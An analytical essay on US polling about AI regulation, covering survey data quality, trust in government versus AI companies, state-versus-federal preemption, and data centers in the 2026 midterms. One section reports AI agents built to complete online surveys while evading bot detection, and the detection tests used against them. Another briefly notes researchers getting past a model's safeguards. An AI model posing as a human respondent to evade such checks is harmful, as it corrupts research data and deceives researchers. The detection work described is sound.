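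These measures are probably more useful than the checks within the survey. According to Mercer, checks for people who answer too fast or give the same answer to every question in a list miss most bogus respondents. Many attention checks miss them too, and some confuse honest people. Verasight used all three kinds of check in March.

Mercer also tested whether matching respondents to voter files would remove bogus ones, and found that it made the data slightly worse. Before any screening, 7% of his sample answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, a pattern that almost no honest person would produce. Among the people he could match, the share was 12%, and among matched people under 30 it was 25%. Matching removed the people who had refused to give their names and addresses, who were mostly careful respondents concerned about privacy. It kept some bogus respondents who had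 supplied matchable details, which may have belonged to somebody else.

Matched respondents were also more likely to choose whichever answer came first. On 13 questions for which Mercer varied the order, an answer gained an average of nine points when listed first instead of last, compared with seven points before matching. This matters for the Verasight poll because its dashboard lists "significant regulation" first. If the poll's voters saw that order and were affected as much, a balanced order would have lowered the 57% by about half of nine points, to between 52% and 53%.

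That is probably too pessimistic. Mercer bought his sample from a marketplace, and half the people in it refused to be matched. Verasight's members had already confirmed a phone number and supplied personal details when they joined, so there were fewer privacy-minded people for matching to exclude. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a panel like Verasight's, but the firm could easily do so by reversing the answers for half of its next sample.

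The poll's overall results are more reliable than its results for small groups. Pew Research Center says opt-in polls can come close to random samples in measuring the opinions of all adults, but have produced serious errors for young adults. Bogus respondents often claim to be young. Verasight's figures for people under 30 therefore warrant more caution than its overall figure of 57%.

### The missing margin and weights

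Verasight did not publish a margin of error or a list of weights for the AI survey. This is unusual for the firm, which belongs to the Transparency Initiative of the pollsters' association and advertises a transparency score of ten out of ten from the Roper Center, a polling archive. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) gives both the margin of error and the weights for a Verasight survey of 1,566 adults a month earlier.

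From 6 to 16 March, Verasight (2026) ran another survey for its clients, of 5,000 adults in five groups of 1,000. It reported margins of error of 3.4 to 3.6 points for the groups, which imply design effects of about 1.2 to 1.35. These are better guides than the 1.4 from June because the AI survey used the same panel and began the day after this survey ended. They give a margin of about two points for the 2,840 voters.

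The missing list of weights is a bigger gap, because a sample of registered voters needs different weighting targets from a sample of adults. Young people, for example, are a smaller share of registered voters than of adults. Still, the party balance can't affect the 57% much. After matching, Mercer's sample favored Kamala Harris by seven points in an election she lost by about two. An error that size would move about 4.5% of voters from one side to the other. Democrats and Republicans in Verasight's poll were 11 points apart on significant regulation, so the same error would add only half a point to the total. Verasight also usually weights by 2024 vote, which would correct such an error.

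Verasight checked its panel against election results by comparing more than 7,000 of its 2025 interviews with the outcomes in Virginia, New Jersey, California and New York City. By the firm's own assessment, its average error on the winning margin across six races was 1.5 points and its largest was 2.6. That is a good record, and it suggests that the weighted panel has about the right mix of Democrats and Republicans. It is weaker evidence that the panel represents voters' views on AI, because people who answer online surveys for points may be more at ease with technology than other people who vote the same way.

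### AI programs that fill in surveys

AI may have answered some of the poll. In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper about an AI program he had built to take surveys on its own. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood called such programs a potentially existential threat to online survey research.

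Other survey researchers thought Westwood had gone too far. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program can finish a survey from a link much more easily than it can stay in a panel, where it would need a credible account and a consistent history over months. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they aren't neutral, and the journal that published Westwood rejected their reply. But their distinction is a good one, and it favors firms that run their own panels.

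Verasight (2026) says two independent studies found "near zero evidence" of AI agents in its data. The first is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific paid for. Its researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They looked for AI with an automated check of each respondent's browser and six tests of behavior, such as mouse movements. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and no more than 1% from any other platform. They found that the platforms differed much more in how carefully the humans answered.

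The weak point is that outsiders can't inspect the main tool. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific. He told Retraction Watch, for its article *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that in a trial the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood, who declined to join the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not released the check to other researchers. The trial also covered only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, so it can't show how well the check would work against a program designed to beat it.

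Verasight doesn't name the second study, but it is almost certainly the one by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Verasight reproduces a post in which another Dartmouth professor, Brendan Nyhan, says that Prolific, Verasight and CloudResearch Connect have low rates of apparent bots, and those are the three platforms with the lowest rates in that paper. (Nyhan is also a Verasight customer whose praise appears on the firm's website.)

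The nine academics who wrote the paper tried their tests on people in person, as the Prolific team did on a smaller scale. They gave 12 tests to 211 people and kept the five that humans rarely failed and ordinary AI agents often failed. One test looked for typing that was too fast or too even. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The academics then counted how many respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of the five.

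| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0 |

Verasight's 8.6% is low for the industry but not "near zero", and Zhang and colleagues found it significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. Verasight itself, in describing Nyhan's post, calls the rates "low, though not zero". The 8.6% comes from nine people out of 105, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Some of the nine may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up an answer.

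Even taken at face value, the 8.6% rate wouldn't overturn the poll's results. If that share of Verasight's voters were AI agents and every agent chose significant regulation, 53% of the humans would still have chosen it. If every agent chose something weaker, the human figure would be 62%. Human support for significant regulation would fall just below half only if the rate were near the top of the range and every agent chose significant regulation. The 91% figure would hardly change in any of these cases.

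A week after the paper appeared, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) gave a more pessimistic reading in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, writing that the tests confirmed significant AI penetration on all the major platforms. That overstates the result for Prolific, whose rate didn't differ significantly from that of people tested in person. They have better grounds to worry about the future. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the researchers never caught, and the main obstacle to using it was that each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. AI costs have been falling fast, so that obstacle may not last.

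They also point out that the people who deploy these agents are ordinary survey-takers trying to earn a few dollars. This is a particular problem for Verasight's kind of verification, because a panel member who lets an AI agent answer for her has a real phone, address and voting record. She would pass the voter-file check as easily as someone who answers the questions herself.

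## What rules voters want and whom they trust to make them

In Verasight's April report, 91% of voters wanted significant or some government regulation of AI, but only 28% said the government should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and 43% named the companies that develop the technology. At least 34% of voters must have both named the companies and wanted significant or some regulation. That minimum is about four in five of those who named the companies.

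### Responsibility and authority

Most of these people probably want companies to make AI safe and the government to check that they do. Drug regulation already works this way, since drug makers test their own products before the government approves them. Someone who wants the same for AI could ask for significant regulation and still think safety is mainly the companies' job.

"Responsible" can also mean "to blame". A voter may have named the companies because she wants them held liable when their products hurt somebody, which would also require laws and courts.

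Other voters may want companies to police themselves with little government involvement, but they are probably a minority. In June, 20% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute chose a "light-touch" option in which the government would "step in mainly after problems occur".

The party figures also suggest that voters who named the companies weren't opposing regulation. Democrats in Verasight's poll were 11 points more likely than Republicans to want significant regulation, but only two points less likely to name the companies. Primary voters fit this reading less well, since they wanted stricter regulation and were less likely to name the companies. Verasight could settle the matter by publishing how the 43% who named the companies answered the regulation question.

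Another 26% of voters chose an independent third party, which Verasight offered as a separate answer. Adding the 28% who chose the government brings the share who wanted somebody outside the industry in charge to 54%.

### Safety tests, outside review and the power to block a release

In June, Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults about more specific proposals. It found that 89% favored making AI companies publish the safety tests of their most powerful systems, and 89% favored independent review before release, while 81% favored letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Republicans and Democrats were never more than four points apart, according to Verasight.

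Support for the power to block was also less intense. Verasight reported in July that 45% strongly supported it, while 55% strongly supported publishing the tests. Older people felt more strongly about all three rules.

Respondents could only support or oppose each rule, and they read no argument against any of them. The rule on blocking releases was also hard to oppose because it applied only to systems found to be risky, and few people would defend releasing one. Verasight didn't specify who would decide that a system was risky or how large the risk would have to be, and a company and a regulator would probably disagree about both.

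The AI Policy Institute's June poll gives some idea of how much hearing the arguments first affects people's answers. For some proposals, the institute only asked whether people agreed, while for others it gave the case for and against before asking.

| Proposal | For (%) | Against (%) | Not sure (%) | Objection in the question? | Poll, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | 89 | 11 | Not offered | No | Verasight |
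| Independent review before release | 89 | 11 | Not offered | No | Verasight |
| An "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86 | 6 | 9 | No | AI Policy Institute |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82 | 8 | 10 | No | AI Policy Institute |
| Federal power to block risky systems | 81 | 19 | Not offered | No | Verasight |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 70 | 14 | 17 | Yes | AI Policy Institute |
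| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69 | 14 | 17 | Yes | AI Policy Institute |
| Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64 | 16 | 19 | Yes | AI Policy Institute |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing office | 64 | 17 | 20 | Yes | AI Policy Institute |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55 | 26 | 19 | Yes | AI Policy Institute |

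Every proposal presented without an objection got at least 81% support, and every proposal presented with one got 70% or less. The proposals differ, so the objections may not explain the whole gap. But support was also lower with an objection in the closest match between the two pollsters. Verasight's independent review had 89% for and 11% against, while the institute's bill requiring safety tests, which came with an objection, had 71% for and 13% against. Opposition was almost the same, and the institute's lower support came mostly with people saying they weren't sure, an option Verasight's survey didn't offer.

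Agreeing with a statement is also a weak commitment. In the institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Yet only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was mandatory standards. The two proposals are similar enough, though not identical, that many people must have agreed with the statement and then preferred something milder.

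Support for barring data centers also depended on the alternative. When voters had to choose between barring new data centers from their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to bar them. Only 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on AI, such as safety requirements and help for workers, so some of the support for a ban came from voters who wanted rules.

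Shared international standards were the least popular proposal in the table, and the parties' views on them depended on the question. Among Republicans, 49% supported the standards and 33% opposed them. But in Fox News's May poll (2026), about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently rather than coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Democrats preferred coordination.

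### Anthropic and the government

In its June survey, Verasight also asked about a dispute in the news at the time. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. The company said that to comply it had to switch them off for all customers.

The government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method for doing so. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the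 concerns, saying it had damaged the government's trust.

The concern came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). They had got past the model's safeguards, so it could find software flaws and potentially exploit them. The government lifted its restrictions at the end of June, but allowed only selected US organizations to use Mythos 5.

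Anthropic said it supported the government's power to stop a release as part of a transparent and fair process set out in law, but that the June order didn't meet this standard. So the 81% who would let the government block risky systems could still think officials misused that power in June.

Verasight gives two end dates for the survey, 19 June and 29 June. The first is probably right, because Verasight's July summary repeats it and 29 June is the day Verasight published its article. The restrictions on Anthropic were in force on both dates. But on 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the release of its new model at the administration's request, so if the survey did run until 29 June, people interviewed after the announcement could have had OpenAI in mind too.

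### Trust and the final say

When asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% of adults chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's headline was that Americans trust the government twice as much. The text of its article omits the 56% who said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

That lack of familiarity is easy to believe, because Verasight found in the same survey that only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. The two-to-one result describes fewer than half of adults and compares the government with a company that many people barely know, so it is weak evidence of how much people trust AI companies generally.

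On another question, about disputes in general, 49% said the government should have the final say, 15% said AI companies should, and 35% weren't sure. This is better evidence because respondents didn't need to know about Anthropic to answer. The wording also favored the companies, as only their answer came with a reason ("since they understand the technology better than regulators"). Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were about equally likely to choose the government.

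In March, by contrast, more adults had named the companies than the government. Opinion may have changed in three months, but the questions were also very different. In March Verasight asked who should be responsible for safety, and in June it asked who should have the final say in a dispute about it. A person can hold the companies responsible for safety and still want the government to be able to overrule them.

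Many people were also suspicious of the regulations that AI companies have proposed. In the poll, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. The other 33% didn't know enough to say. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals mainly served the companies.

### What kind of regulator

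People who don't trust companies to write the rules and hesitate to give the job to the government may prefer someone independent of both. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that independent experts outside the government and the AI industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

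But outside experts can't block a release unless a law gives them that power, so the government would still have to act. One compromise is an agency that neither party controls. A poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" is attractive and removes a common reason to say no, the fear that the other party will run the agency.

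Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reports a similar result from July. Voters in both parties strongly supported a federal AI agency and a safety test designed by the government. This is probably the survey described in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). If so, the agreement between the parties is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose policies that had won bipartisan support in earlier surveys.

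The earlier surveys by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland are more informative because the program briefs people on a topic and has them evaluate arguments for and against each proposal. In summer 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about AI. Many found the argument that regulation could harm innovation convincing, but majorities in both parties still favored five proposals before Congress for federal regulation. This is some of the best evidence that people support specific rules even after hearing the arguments against them.

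The federal government already has a small office for this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests advanced models under agreements with several companies. It exists only by executive action, so a later administration could close it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% wanted Congress to make it permanent, including 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Independents were less sure, with 57% in favor and 29% undecided.

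### Rules for companies and rules for speech

One finding from early 2026 seems to conflict with this support for regulation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, reported that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of AI, the same share that was concerned about everyday use of AI.

FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026) asked only about "the government's role in regulating human expression that involves the use of AI". That covers a law against fake videos of politicians, for example, but hardly a law that makes a company test whether its model can help with bioweapons. FIRE's press release describes the question accurately, but a reader could easily misreport the result as "72% worry about AI regulation".

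The 72% includes 37% who were only "somewhat concerned", the middle of five answers, and 35% who were very or extremely concerned. More people (41%) were very or extremely concerned about everyday use of AI. FIRE asked these questions after showing respondents the text of the First Amendment and asking how secure free speech was, so respondents were already thinking about censorship.

Answers to FIRE's more specific questions varied. In the detailed results, 74% were at least somewhat concerned that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of elected officials. (FIRE's press release (2026) gives 72% for this question too, apparently by mistake.) Only 47% were as concerned that such laws could discourage people from sharing content on social media. People seem to worry most about politicians protecting themselves. The worry is plausible, since FIRE was tracking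 bills in 14 states that would make some AI depictions of politicians a crime.

In the same survey, 59% had very little or no confidence that President Trump would protect their First Amendment rights, and 53% said the same of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Verasight's questions mention only "the government", and a voter who supports regulation in principle may feel differently when she pictures a politician she distrusts enforcing it.

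### Four polls on state and federal rules

Poll results also seem to conflict on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. The debate is about preemption, in which a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, reported that 75% of voters want a single national AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on marriage and family life, reported that voters reject preemption by three to one. Both polls date from late 2025.

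TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "don't know" option. At first, 71% chose the national policy. Morning Consult, which ran the poll, then presented a series of statements, nearly all in favor of national rules, about small companies struggling with 50 sets of laws and about China overtaking the United States. When it asked the question again, 75% chose the national policy, and TechNet listed this second result first among its key findings.

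The arguments barely changed voters' answers, so the result is due more to the choice they were given, because fifty separate policies sound messy. But TechNet didn't ask about blocking state laws, and 70% of the same voters agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

TechNet also overstated another result. Its press release says 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI (TechNet, 2025). The statement voters read was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a local government to set.

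In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, YouGov asked whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Respondents opposed this by 57% to 19%, with 24% unsure. This wording, by contrast, encourages opposition, because it puts preemption in an unrelated bill and doesn't mention any federal rules that would replace the state ones. Some respondents may have objected to the method, and others to leaving AI without rules.

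The institute also exaggerated a little when it wrote that majorities "across parties" reject preemption. Only 43% of Trump voters opposed the provision, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters a middle position, and half agreed that states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation". Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not let states regulate AI at all, and 14% weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the first group supports state regulation only until Congress acts, so an industry group could just as fairly add the first and third groups and say that 66% accept an eventual federal takeover.

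The Annenberg Public Policy Center used the most neutral wording, asking in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI. Of those surveyed, 52% said federal, 15% said state and 33% weren't sure. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to choose the states, at 15% each. Only 1% of the same sample was unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, so many people with an opinion on that question had none about which level of government should lead.

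All four results can be true at once. A voter might want Congress to pass a national law but want states to protect people in the meantime. She would choose TechNet's national policy, oppose the provision in the military bill, pick the AI Policy Institute's middle answer and tell the Annenberg center that the federal government should lead. The table shows how each group in the AI Policy Institute's poll would probably answer the other three questions.

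| View of state rules | Share (%) | TechNet's choice | Blocking states in a military bill | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow until Congress acts | 50 | National | Oppose | Federal |
| Allow states their own rules | 20 | State | Oppose | State |
| Don't allow | 16 | National | Support | Federal |
| Not sure | 14 | Either | Not sure | Not sure |

On these assumptions, between 66% and 80% of voters would choose a national policy; TechNet found 71% and then 75%. An estimated 16% would support the provision in the military bill, and the Institute for Family Studies found 19%. An estimated 20% would prefer state leadership, and the Annenberg center found 15%. The estimates are further off for opposition to the provision (70% estimated, 57% found) and for federal leadership (66% estimated, 52% found), mostly because more people were unsure in those polls. The surveys were months apart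 and used different samples, so this only shows that the four results are compatible.

None of the four included a question on whether a weak federal law should override a stricter state one, which is the issue that would divide the two sides in Congress. The half who would let states regulate "until" Congress acts might accept a weaker federal law, or they might have assumed that it would be at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

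## Whether the opinion moves elections and law

AI was a minor issue for most voters in early 2026. In January, Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it was rising faster than any other. By the middle of the year, only 6% of registered voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people when they name their concerns or decide how to vote. Verasight's 91% figure measures support for regulation but doesn't measure its salience.

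### Popular ideas that fail

Background checks for gun buyers are the standard American example of a widely supported idea with little political effect. In January 2013, a month after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, 85% of Americans favored checks on private sales and sales at gun shows, according to Pew Research Center's *In Gun Control Debate, Several Options Draw Majority Support* (2013). That April, a Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

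The same Pew survey helps explain the defeat. Of the people who put gun rights first, 23% had given money to an organization that takes a position on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. The gun rights group were also about twice as likely to have contacted a public official about gun policy. Senators who voted no mildly disappointed a great many people, but few of those people would choose a candidate based on the issue, while the smaller group they pleased might do so.

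Polls may also have overstated support for background checks. In November 2016, ballot measures to require them narrowly lost in Maine and passed in Nevada with just over 50% of the vote. Opponents had campaigned against the measures, which contained details that most pollsters' questions leave out.

Support for AI rules could fail in either way. The midterms of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, provide some evidence about both. Most of that evidence concerns data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on, rather than rules for AI itself.

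### Where the 56% comes from

Soon after the election, a headline said that 56% of voters had cited AI as a factor in their vote. It appears in *Tech Insider* (2026), a short post in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, republished an article from another website. The figure almost certainly comes from the NBC News exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" one (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

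So the headline left out the data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same result as being about "AI data centers", so the question may have been only about them. If so, a voter worried about her electricity bill would count toward the 56%, but one worried about AI and bioweapons might not.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because American networks have long shared exit polls, and both NBC News and CBS News found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community.

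Voters in the NBC News exit poll could rate as many issues as important as they liked. 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centers, those shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. When a voter rates almost every issue that highly, it is hard to tell which ones moved her vote.

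The 56%, like Verasight's 91%, combines the strongest answer with a milder one, so the share of voters who gave the strongest answer is more informative. That share was 23% in the NBC News exit poll. The AP Voter Poll, which questioned about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), had a similar result. Lundry reports that about one in four of its respondents called AI data centers crucial.

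### An experiment on the wording

A TrueDot.ai poll in late October tested how much the format of such questions matters. OpenAI paid for the poll, which randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. TrueDot asked the first half how much weight they gave to candidates' positions on data centers, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. It then asked only those people how much.

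OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the random division makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about five points. If the same habit inflated the NBC News result in the same proportion, the true figure would be about 32% rather than 56%.

The figures are far lower when respondents pick a single top issue. In the TrueDot poll, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked the issue 14th of 15. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% also called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason.

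The lowest figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that among the things that drove people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent." Mills (2026) reports the remark in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* without the sample size or the exact question, so the figure deserves less weight than the other results.

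| What people answered | Share (%) | Poll, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers influenced my vote (asked directly) | 57 | TrueDot, October |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56 | NBC News exit poll |
| Data centers influenced my vote (after a yes-or-no question) | 33 | TrueDot, October |
| AI data centers were a crucial factor | About 25 | AP Voter Poll |
| AI and data centers were a crucial factor | 23 | NBC News exit poll |
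| AI data centers are the country's top issue | 3 | NBC News, October |
| Data centers are the top issue in my vote | 3 | TrueDot, October |
| AI drove my vote | 1 | Cygnal, after the election |

A question about voters' top issue can miss concerns that they consider part of another issue. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in the TrueDot poll, and, as Reason argues, a voter angry about her bill would probably name the cost of living. That is a fair reason to think that data centers mattered to more than 3% of voters. The argument is weaker for AI regulation, because few people would consider a safety test a cost-of-living issue.

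Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, Buchanan said. The question presupposed that Democrats should crack down on some industry, but the ranking resembles Verasight's, in which pharmaceuticals and AI were the two industries that most adults wanted strictly regulated. So the 1% doesn't contradict Verasight's 91%, as most people seem to want AI companies regulated but to vote on other issues.

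### Forty of forty-one local votes

Data centers were also on the ballot directly. Mills reports that opponents won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. Lundry, who built an election-night tracker for these votes, counts 46 wins for the side favoring restrictions out of 47 measures in ten states.

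Opposition to data centers therefore carried over from polls to votes, as support for background checks in Maine did not. The restricting side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes on Lundry's count, close to the 76% of voters in the exit polls who opposed a data center in their community. But the places that voted weren't typical, since a town usually holds such a vote because a developer has made a proposal or residents have organized against one. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures to overturn four rezonings, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

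These results are weak evidence of support for AI rules, because people had many other reasons to vote against data centers. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities, and 65% were opposed. The researchers' article *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned the quality of life nearby. In the TrueDot poll, 23% named electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15% named harms from AI.

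Voters were also more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A voter who objects mainly to having one nearby may have no strong view on what AI companies do elsewhere.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek webinar, thought that wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw data centers. That seems likely, because some people in Cygnal's focus groups worried that data centers would expand surveillance, and others called them "soulless" buildings where nobody worked. But the ballot results can't show how much those worries influenced voters compared with noise and water use.

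The side favoring restrictions did much worse on ballot measures that changed local procedures than in advisory votes, which is discouraging for supporters of AI regulation. It averaged 81% in ten advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers in their community, but 51% on five procedural measures that didn't mention data centers. The only defeat was one of these five, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted opposed requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

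Most AI safety proposals are procedures of this kind. Nine in ten adults told Verasight in June that they wanted independent review of powerful AI systems before release, but a referendum on it might be much closer, especially if the ballot text was dull and opponents had money. The local votes suggest that people find it easier to vote against a building than for a procedure, but there were only five, and none was about AI models, so they are thin evidence of how such a referendum would go.

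### Whether data centers won seats for Democrats

Democrats campaigned on the issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. By some estimates, the advertisements cost $60 million. The group had found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for the message unless their own polling supported it.

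This is good evidence of what campaigns believed, at least. But the most common advertisements tied Big Tech and data centers to living costs or corruption in Washington, the two issues that voters in the exit poll cared about most. Few were about testing AI models or anything else that Verasight's respondents might have had in mind when they chose "significant regulation".

Several Democrats who ran against data centers won prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

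If 3% of Ohio voters put data centers first, as in the national polls, and all of them switched from Husted to Brown because of it, the margin between the candidates would have moved by six points, just about enough to account for Brown's victory. If half of them would have voted for Brown anyway, the shift would have been only three points. The issue may have mattered more in Ohio than elsewhere, since 21 of the 47 local measures were there, so it is possible but unproven that it decided the race.

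CBS News (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. That result can mislead because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. Nationally, 87% of Democrats were opposed, compared with 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. CBS News points out that most Republicans disliked having a data center nearby but still voted Republican, which suggests that party mattered more to them than this issue.

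Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, publicized a Hart Research exit poll in which voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters in the NBC News exit poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). The lead on data centers could simply reflect the party's general popularity.

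Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between a progressive and a conservative position on each of 17 issues. Its report *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) gives a 48-point lead for more regulation against AI's risks, compared with 36 points for the progressive position on health care. Among people who had newly turned out for Democrats, the lead on AI was nearly 70 points, but the leads on immigration and the Epstein files were about as large, so the newcomers' views on AI don't stand out as a reason for their votes.

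### Reading a wave

A cause is hard to identify mainly because Republicans lost nearly everywhere. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a winning coalition united against President Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. In such a year, almost any trait common among Republicans in competitive seats will also be common among the losers.

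Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) uses the magazine's scores of every member of Congress on AI policy, from skeptic to booster, and reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were boosters. That figure alone doesn't show that voters punished them for their AI positions. If 87% of the Republicans who defended competitive seats were boosters, the figure would be the same even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare boosters with skeptics in equally competitive seats. The Senate figure is weaker still, because Newsweek reports that 60% of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores when only two did. The magazine seems to have counted a third because she received AI industry money.

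An analysis of advertising data, however, found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack. Democrats may also have used the message most in difficult districts, where they would have done worse anyway.

A more convincing test would compare neighboring precincts with similar voting histories, some near a proposed data center and some not, to see whether the swing to Democrats between 2024 and 2026 was larger near the proposed sites. Trump was unpopular in both groups, so his unpopularity would largely cancel out. The test would still measure the effect of data centers rather than of views on AI regulation, which don't follow an obvious geographic pattern.

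### The money on each side

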